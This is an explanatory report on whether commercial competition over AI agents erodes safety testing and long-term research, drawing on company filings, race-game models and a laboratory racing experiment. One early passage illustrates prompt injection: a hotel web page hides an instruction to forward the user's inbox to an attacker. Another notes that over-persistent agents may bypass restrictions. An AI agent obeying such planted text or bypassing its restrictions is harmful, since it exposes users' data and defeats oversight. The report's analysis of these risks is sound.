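# Competition over AI agent products and its effect on safety work and research priorities inside AI companies

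## What agent products are and how competition could affect safety work

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell agents that write software and do office work, as do Google, Microsoft and many smaller firms. Most of these products run on a few frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The companies that train those models also do much of the work meant to keep them from causing harm.

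Critics argue that the contest to sell agents draws people, computing power and authority away from that safety work, and away from long-term research, which has no planned product and may take years to be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns on AI safety, accuses the companies of "moving fast and breaking things" to win market share, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. Both sides accept that safety work can slow a company down in a race, but they disagree about whether the companies keep doing it despite that.

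### Agents and chatbots

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used products that met four conditions. Each had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user and break a broad goal into smaller steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. Each also had to be able to change something in its environment, not just converse, and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. The 30 products consist of 12 chat applications with tools, 5 products that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

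Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often do harm when a person acts on their output, from agents, which can do harm directly. Travel booking shows the difference. OpenAI advertises its "dots" agents for jobs that include travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a train that arrives before a meeting on the 14th, and the chatbot misreads the date and recommends one on the 15th. The user still has to go to the railway's website to book and will probably notice the mistake there. An agent that misreads the date in the same way buys the ticket with the user's card and emails the client to confirm the arrival. The user can get the charge refunded but still has to clear up the client's confusion.

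An agent also reads text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions the user did not intend into that text. For example, a hotel's web page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to an attacker's address, and the agent might follow it.

One safeguard is to make the agent stop and ask for the user's approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does this before a checkout. When Staufer and colleagues examined Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, at the end of 2025, it ran without such stops once the user had started it. Each stop makes a product slower and more tiresome to use, so a company competing with others has a commercial reason to ask less often. Competition can therefore affect safety through small design choices, even if the safety team's budget doesn't change.

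### Why agents sharpen competition

Businesses pay for agents by the amount of work done. Anthropic charges mainly by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and an agent that spends an hour on a software fault calls the model many times, while a chatbot would answer once. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Demand for the coding agent Codex has driven part of OpenAI's recent growth, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

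Sources disagree about how hard it is for these customers to leave. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives, which found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. The poll was run by Zapier, which sells automation software and so has an interest in the answer. ITPro also describes an actual shutdown in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone to comply with a government order. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software firm Avantra, recalls that teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. By contrast, the developer Lasn argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* (2026) that a customer can swap one model for another in an afternoon,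 because its software, instructions and data stay on its own computers.

The disagreement over how easily customers can switch agents matters less for safety than one might expect, because companies are under pressure to launch quickly either way. If switching is hard, the first company to sell a firm a good agent keeps the account, and companies that launch late lose sales. If switching is easy, a company has to respond quickly to each rival release or lose its existing customers.

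No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed models by about four months on average. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue came from customers moving to the newest version of something they would have bought anyway, so the figure does not measure what a delay would cost. Still, an executive who knows the figure is unlikely to see three extra months of testing as a minor delay.

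Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over the first nine months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Anthropic filed the prospectus behind these figures, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and amended it in November. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the interim ones, so the 2025 figure has presumably been audited and the 2026 figures most likely have not, which makes them harder to compare.

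OpenAI is still a private company, and its latest revenue figure is less reliable. *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026) reports roughly $50 billion as of September, an unaudited annualised rate that projects a full year from a shorter period. An earlier report of nearly $70 billion was wrong because investors had calculated OpenAI's revenue using a method that fits Anthropic's way of counting. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $68 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently, so the exact gap is unreliable. These figures also cover everything the companies sell, not just agents.

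### How an AI company divides its work

The details vary by company, but the same four kinds of work recur. Long-term researchers look for new methods and try to understand how models work. Training teams use a known method, large amounts of data and many chips to build the next frontier model. Product teams build things that people pay for. Safety teams are harder to classify because some do research that could belong to the long-term group, some test models shortly before release, and some watch for misuse afterwards.

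All of them need computing power. The same chips can serve a paying customer, train the next model, run a speculative experiment or test an agent for a week. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). It has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will use. In the short run, installed chips and staff are tighter constraints than money. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the filing, which is small for a company with that revenue.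 An engineer who can build a realistic test for an agent can usually build the agent too.

The remaining two are launch dates and the right to delay a release. The right to delay probably matters more than any budget, because even a small safety team that has it can stop a product, while a large team without it can only advise. Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. So companies do sometimes hold back, but it is much harder to learn from outside who in a company can insist on it, and against whose wishes.

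### From a trained model to a launched agent

A careful launch starts with tests of the model alone, though the industry has no single required procedure, and companies take the steps in different orders or repeat them. Testers check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could act for long periods without supervision. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its written rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires.

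Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, and testers check whether it refuses harmful requests and keeps to the task it was given. After OpenAI halted a release in September 2026, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that a model has to stay within its scope but must also avoid "laziness" when a task meets friction (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth*, 2026). An agent has to persist through obstacles to be useful, but too much persistence may lead it to bypass restrictions.

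Product engineers next connect the model to its tools, and several of their decisions affect safety. They choose which files and accounts the agent can reach, which actions need approval, and whether the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from spreading easily. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs on a hosted virtual computer whose terminal has limited network access.

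Testers can evaluate the whole agent only after the company has combined the model with planning, memory and tools. This testing matters because the combination produces behaviour that the model does not show on its own. Testers plant prompt injections in web pages and watch what the agent does with the user's data. Some companies also bring in outside testers. The company then decides whether to launch, and may publish a system card, which reports tests, risks and safeguards. After launch, automated classifiers and monitoring staff look for attacks and misuse, and a stop control lets the user halt the agent partway through a task.

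Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied, and documentation of outside testing for three. They used public information, and only four companies sent substantive corrections, so products without documentation may still have been tested.

Testers cannot examine a finished agent until product engineers have nearly finished it, so if the launch date is fixed and the engineers run late, testers have less time for the last round of tests. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of a similar problem, that new models could arrive so quickly that the company lacks time to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is not an admission that tests have been cut short. Internal deployment, a company's use of a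 model in its own work, can also begin well before the public launch, and steps that a company ties to the launch date do not cover that earlier use.

### The four links

The claim that competition harms safety is a chain of four claims, and any of them can be true while the next is false.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' moves change a company's priorities | Dated plans, memos or testimony in which leaders change course because of a rival's product | The change was under way before the rival moved |
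| Changed priorities move resources | Staff numbers and computing allocations before and after | Leaders talk differently, but teams keep their people and chips |
| Moved resources reduce safety work before launch | Shorter test periods, dropped safeguards, overruled objections | Other staff or better tools do the same tests as thoroughly |
| Less safety work leads to worse outcomes | Incidents that investigators trace to a skipped test or missing safeguard | Equally thorough testing would have missed the fault |

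A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of its four links had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, to take an invented figure, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance of holding. Agents could still be unsafe if the chain broke, since safety work can fall short for reasons unrelated to competition.

A claim that competition reduces safety work also has to specify what that work is measured against. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly twelvefold in 2025. A safety team that tripled over the same year would have grown in headcount but shrunk relative to the business, and it might or might not have kept pace with the models' capabilities. Critics and companies can each choose the measure that supports their case and both be accurate.

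Safety outcomes are the hardest part to assess. Incident counts are misleading because a company that searches thoroughly for problems and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight of their safety categories. It was also one of the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns.

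### Other explanations for a reorganisation

Suppose a company closes a long-term safety team a month after a rival launches a successful agent. Competition is the obvious explanation, but at least four others also fit.

The company's scientists may have disagreed about whether the team's approach would ever work. If so, the disagreement should predate the rival's product, and the chips should go to other research rather than to a product. Or the company may be cutting costs, in which case teams unrelated to safety should lose people too. A third possible cause is poor management, since unclear reporting lines and broken promises drive people out of any group, whether or not a rival threatens it.

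The companies' most natural defence is that they moved safety specialists into product teams because agents now go wrong in products. This is worth taking seriously. Someone has to choose an agent's permissions and decide when it must stop for approval while the product is being designed, and a separate team that sees the product only at the end is too late to do this. But the defence can be checked. If it holds, the specialists should still be doing safety work a year later, testing should last at least as long as before, and someone outside the product team's chain of command should still be able to delay a launch. Long-term safety research is the work most likely to disappear in such a move, because product teams have no immediate need for it.

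These explanations overlap with competition, most clearly in the case of cost cutting. A company that trims research to survive a price war is cutting costs because of competition. TechCentral.ie cites figures from the investment research firm Morningstar showing that the price of a given amount of AI text processing, at the same level of performance, fell 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Rivals undercutting one another account for a large part of any such fall.

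The same suspicion should apply when a company appears to choose caution. Hindustan Times reports that some sceptics say OpenAI and Anthropic put off their share offerings for financial rather than safety reasons. The reason for delaying a model can be just as unclear, because an agent that acts outside its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell.

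## What economic models predict

Economists and AI researchers have modeled the race between AI developers as a game in which each firm does what serves it best, given what it expects its rivals to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. These models can show when a company would benefit from cutting its safety work, but not whether any company has done so.

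Most of these models treat a firm as a single decision-maker, so they are relevant to the first three links but explain little about how competitive pressure spreads inside a company. The fourth link, that less safety means more disasters, is built into the models as an assumption.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

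A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its system works, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt in second place has a high e, while one that could still do well there has a low e.

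Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the second team accepts defeat, the leader's system works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. If it wants to overtake, it has to make up the gap by giving up precautions, so its own safety level must be just under s − D. That is also its expected payoff, since a winner gets 1 when its system works. The second team therefore overtakes when

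s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. The second team would then have to drop its own safety level to 0.2 to get ahead, which would be worth 0.2, the same as staying behind (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25. Raising e to 1 lowers the limit to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

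So a company can be careful only if it has a comfortable lead over its rivals. The leader in the AI market changes often, which corresponds to a small D.

Extra teams usually make things worse because the best two of many tend to be close together. The authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more to the outcome than skimping on precautions does. With n teams the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

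| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The outcome is safest in every column when teams know nothing about where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. A team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut would let it win, and the leader has to respond to that.

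Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

### When careless development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which firms tend to copy whichever firms are earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium. The firms race over many rounds, earning a little from their current products in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm skips them and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be found out in any round,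 and then it earns nothing from that round.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to win the prize. In a short race, the prize B is much larger than what firms earn along the way. Two safe firms finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each averages B/2W per round. Two unsafe firms finish v times as fast and average vB/2W each, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both firms are therefore better off if both are safe, provided that (1 − p)v < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v.

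Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher than that. When a safe firm meets an unsafe one, the safe firm loses the prize and the unsafe firm averages (1 − p)vB/W. Summed over both kinds of opponent, a safe firm earns B/2W and an unsafe firm earns 3(1 − p)vB/2W, so safety has the advantage only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If carelessness makes a firm 50% faster, the two thresholds are a 33% and a 78% chance of a setback. Between them, carelessness spreads even though all the firms would earn more if all were careful. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps there. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. Below 33%, they count unsafe development as the better outcome. That conclusion needs some caution because they measure welfare as the average payoff of the racing firms, which leaves out harm to customers and bystanders.

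In a long race, income from current products matters more than the distant prize. Speed wins a firm a larger share of each round's sales but not the whole market, and safe firms do much better. The chance of being caught also becomes important. Under some conditions in the model, firms are more careful than is good for their average payoff. Adding firms widens the dilemma zone in both kinds of race, and in the short race it also eliminates the zone where safety spreads by itself.

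The agent business has features of both the long race and the short one. Companies earn a great deal from products they sell today, which fits the long race. But an executive who believes that a decisive technical lead is two years away is in the short race, regardless of current sales. How carefully a company launches a product could therefore depend on what its leaders expect to happen next.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a version of the model to interpret a laboratory experiment with human players. This version adds a firm that starts out unsafe and then copies its opponent's last move. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, firms that are always unsafe come to dominate. At 60%, firms that start unsafe and then copy dominate, and at 90%, firms that start safe and then copy do. One strategy dominates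 clearly when firms imitate success closely. Fitting the model to the human players requires much more random behaviour, which produces a mix of strategies.

### Dividing a budget and watching rivals

Unlike the two race models above, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes a budget. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same pool of industry resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. Of all the race models, this is the closest to the second and third links because it deals with how firms allocate chips and people.

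In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. Extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because each can then increase safety as well as speed, but raise it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few competitors.

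One modeling result is that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals' best response is to slow down as well. A promise the firm could drop next quarter wouldn't have this effect. The result goes against the familiar argument that a cautious company merely hands the market to a reckless one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms care only about profit.

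Two tied firms that reach the edge of what is known to be safe can either race or keep to the pace of safety knowledge. If both race, their profits grow at a yearly rate k, and they face a disaster rate of h per year. If both hold back, the risk is zero but profits grow at only gk, where g is the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both are better off holding back when h exceeds (1 − g)k. For example, if racing adds 10% a year to profits and g is one half, the threshold is 5% a year. Below that threshold, two profit-seeking firms would both rather race, at a yearly risk of catastrophe that most of the public would find appalling.

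Even above the threshold, restraint isn't guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In this model, unlike in the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, information makes restraint easier. If firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams set their safety level once, so if they know a rival is close, they can only use that to judge how little safety they need to cut. Firms that can respond use the same knowledge to answer a rival that speeds up, which discourages the rival from trying. AI companies are closer to the second case because they release models every few months,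 but they also use new models internally before release, where rivals can't see them.

A company with no competitors could still hurry because it is impatient for profits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this impatience from two other obstacles to slowing down, the risk that firms impose on one another and the contest for the prize.

### Choices inside a firm

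*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) helps explain how companies lose valuable work that is hard to see. In its model, an employee has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure, and spends each additional hour on whichever task pays more. In the simplest version, where the tasks are equally tiring and the employee has no other reason to prefer either, even a small bonus for the measured task leads the employee to abandon the other.

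The theory predicts cuts to both long-term research and safety work, because long-term research may produce no visible results for years and the accidents that safety work prevents leave no trace. The theory doesn't include rivals, but they are easy to add, because a company that has just watched a competitor launch is likely to give more weight to launch dates and usage figures. The same problem arises within safety work. A manager can count how many planted prompt injections an agent resists, but can't count the failures that nobody thought to look for, so the theory predicts that effort will shift towards tests that produce scores.

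Holmström and Milgrom suggest fixed pay for people whose important tasks are hard to measure, or separate jobs for the measurable and unmeasurable work. That is an argument against moving safety specialists into product teams, at least if the company then judges them by the product's launch and sales. The theory probably overstates the risk that people who chose safety work because they care about it will neglect it, since its simplest version leaves out that motive. Their managers may not share the motive, however.

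James March, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), distinguishes searching for new possibilities from improving things that already work. Improvement brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results will do more and more of it and eventually have nothing new to improve. A team looking for a successor to today's training methods usually can't prove its worth the way a team that makes a coding agent 5% better this month can.

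By March's argument, research into why models misbehave is exploration, so it should shrink along with other long-term research. Routine testing before launch could well improve, because an organisation gets better at it through repetition. March also points out that competition can favour exploration when there are many rivals. Against a single rival of equal average quality, an unpredictable approach wins about half the time, about as often as a steady one. Against dozens of rivals, only an exceptional result comes first, and steady improvement rarely produces one.

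A third reason to cut research is that competitors may use the results. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), studied the scientific publications of US companies and the patents that cite them between 1980 and 2015. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Suppose a project costs $10 million and earns the company $15 million. If rivals use the published results to take $8 million of those earnings, the company loses $3 million on the project. A company that expects this loss can cancel the project or stop publishing.

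This is a good reason to expect less open research on training methods, but a much weaker reason to expect less safety research. If one company's agent empties a customer's bank account, buyers may become wary of every company's agents, and lawmakers may restrict them all. A company then gains when competitors adopt its safeguards, and it loses by sharing them only if it was using safety as a selling point.

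### When competition makes agents safer

A company gains from testing an agent for another month if the test is expected to save more in accident costs than the delay loses in profit. Suppose the delay loses $20 million and the test lowers the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. If an accident would cost the company $300 million, the test is worth $15 million and the company launches without it. If customers can leave easily and an accident would cost $600 million, the test is worth $30 million and the company waits.

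These figures are invented, but they show that when customers can switch easily to a competitor, an accident costs the company more, and a delay may too. The company's calculation leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor able to sue. If the $300 million accident also did $2 billion of damage to such people, the test would be worth $115 million to society but still only $15 million to the company.

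Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the usual reasons companies make safe products. Buyers pay more for safety, accidents damage reputations, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Like AI companies, drug companies gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because these mechanisms make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

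The authors, all then at OpenAI, doubt that the same mechanisms are strong enough in AI. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex system is, and even its developers may not know. Many of the people harmed will be outsiders, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Regulators may also lack the technical knowledge to set good rules.

Some of these doubts apply less to agents than to AI in general. A business will notice within days if its agent books the wrong tickets, and can switch to another provider, but it's much less likely to notice a vulnerability to prompt injection until someone exploits it.

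Tsoy (2026) builds a formal model of the favourable case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Several firms buy access to one provider's AI model and build competing products on it. Accidents raise a firm's costs through lost reputation or penalties, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training to reduce these costs.

In Tsoy's profit formula, rivalry encourages investment in safety because part of the reward is business taken from the competitor. Suppose two firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs of 0.5 per unit, including accidents and model fees, where 1 is the most any buyer would pay. If one firm cuts its costs to 0.4 by having fewer accidents, its profit before paying for the training rises by 60%, and its rival's falls by 13%. Each firm therefore generally invests more in safety than it would if the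 two were maximising their joint profit.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in both positions, because they sell their own agents and also supply models to other firms. They could therefore have better incentives to build safeguards into their own products than to do safety training on the underlying model, which helps every firm that uses it.

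Tsoy makes two important assumptions. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad advice or offensive output, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety training costs money but doesn't delay the product. The race models assume that safety work slows development, which is the main reason their predictions are pessimistic.

### Conditions for cooperation

Companies that would all prefer a safer race might agree to one. Askell and colleagues describe two companies that can each be careful or careless, and list five conditions that make care more likely. The first is that each company trusts the other to be careful. The next two are that both gain a lot if both are careful and lose a lot if neither is. The last two are that a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by being careless alone.

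A numerical example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to a company if both companies are careful, 2 if both are careless, 5 if it alone is careless and 0 if it alone is careful. If q is the probability that the other company is careful, the expected value of being careful is 4q, and the expected value of being careless is 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2. The second is larger whenever q is below 2, and a probability can't exceed 1, so being careless is always worth more, even to a company that is certain its rival will be careful.

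If buyers notice which company is careless and switch to the careful one, the payoff for being careless alone falls to 3 and the payoff for being careful alone rises to 1. If q is the probability that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is now 3q + 1 for being careful and q + 2 for being careless. A company should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. In the first case, this estimate did not affect the decision.

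Repeated competition also helps agreements hold, because a company that breaks one has to face its rivals again at the next release. Very fast progress weakens this effect, since a company that cheats once might gain a lead that its rivals can never close. Companies also need a way to check on each other, so any joint commitment to slow down, like those that AI leaders discussed in September 2026, would have to provide one.

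Voluntary cooperation on safety has had mixed success in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Most observers consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. This suggests that voluntary cooperation works best when backed by the threat of government penalties.

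### Which assumptions decide the result

How much precautions slow a team down matters most. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, full precautions lower a team's score by one point. Suppose better testing tools halve that reduction. The second team then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 2D/e instead of D/e. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, its safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If precautions made an agent more attractive to buyers and took no extra time, the leader would have no reason to cut them.

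The value of being first is also less certain than researchers who model races usually assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and copy its research. They present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. But even in a race with no finishing line, a company that has to stay ahead release after release has a reason to hurry, provided that being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage.

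Who suffers from a failure, and how soon, may matter more for agents than either of these. If an agent deletes the buyer's files, the buyer is angry the same day and can switch to a competitor. Competition should push companies to fix that kind of fault, but it gives them much less reason to spend months looking for a rare failure that would mostly harm people other than the buyer.

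## Laboratory experiments on racing

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as the economic models assume. Participants compete in a simplified race for real money, and researchers record their choices. The results are mainly evidence about the first link, because players see a rival's move before choosing their next one.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them randomly and anonymously. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy", and the instructions didn't mention AI.

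In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more that round, whatever the rival did. Each unit was worth 2p.

| Player's earnings in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

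Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Between rounds, players could see each other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

A sample screen from the experiment shows a sixth round in which one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, after which the computer ended the race. If both had chosen Safe until then, the Unsafe player would win by 6.5 steps to 6 and have 107.4 units. With a maximum risk of 60%, one Unsafe choice in six rounds means a 10% risk of losing all of those units, so the player's expected earnings would be about 97 units. The rival would get 5.6 units. If both had chosen Safe in the sixth round too, each would have received 56 units.

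Losers kept their earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe, so when the maximum risk was 90%, a player could expect to earn more by losing the race than by winning it. In a nine-round race where one player chooses Safe in the first round and both choose Unsafe otherwise, the winner has 118.4 units but a 90% chance of losing them, so the winner's expected earnings are 11.8 units. The loser keeps 16.6 units.

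### The predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk to influence the choice. The data supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
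|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who never did. Before the race, each player also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

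Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe more often, as one would expect (a figure caption in the paper reverses the direction). The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but that comparison treats paired players as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for pairing, nationality and other characteristics.

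### How players responded to a rival

The most interesting results come from analyses the researchers did not register in advance. These results need more caution, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

In regressions covering 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a fairly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607), which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

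The result is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered. The odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3 (p = 0.057), and a pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real effect. This regression gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, which could hide some imitation, since two players who copy each other's Unsafe moves will both have a high rate.

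The evidence that players respond to a rival's carelessness is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. The response is not unique to races. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that people also copy their opponent's last move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

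The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, emphasises race position, for which the evidence is much weaker. The researchers ran two full versions of their main regression. In the version that accounted for each player's first move, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). In the version without the first move, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

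Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead associate being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression, which assumes race position has the same effect in all situations, also associates being ahead with more Unsafe play, but the result is not statistically significant.

"Drives" is also too strong. A player's position depends on what both players did earlier, so players who are behind may differ from those ahead in other ways. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes. A cleaner test of imitation would use only the second round, because the researchers matched players at random and an opponent's first move can't be a reaction to anything the player did. Their regressions combine all rounds from the second onwards.

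Even if falling behind did lead players to choose Unsafe, fear of losing might not be the reason. A player who is certain to lose earns an extra 1.4 units a round by choosing Unsafe and takes no risk in doing so.

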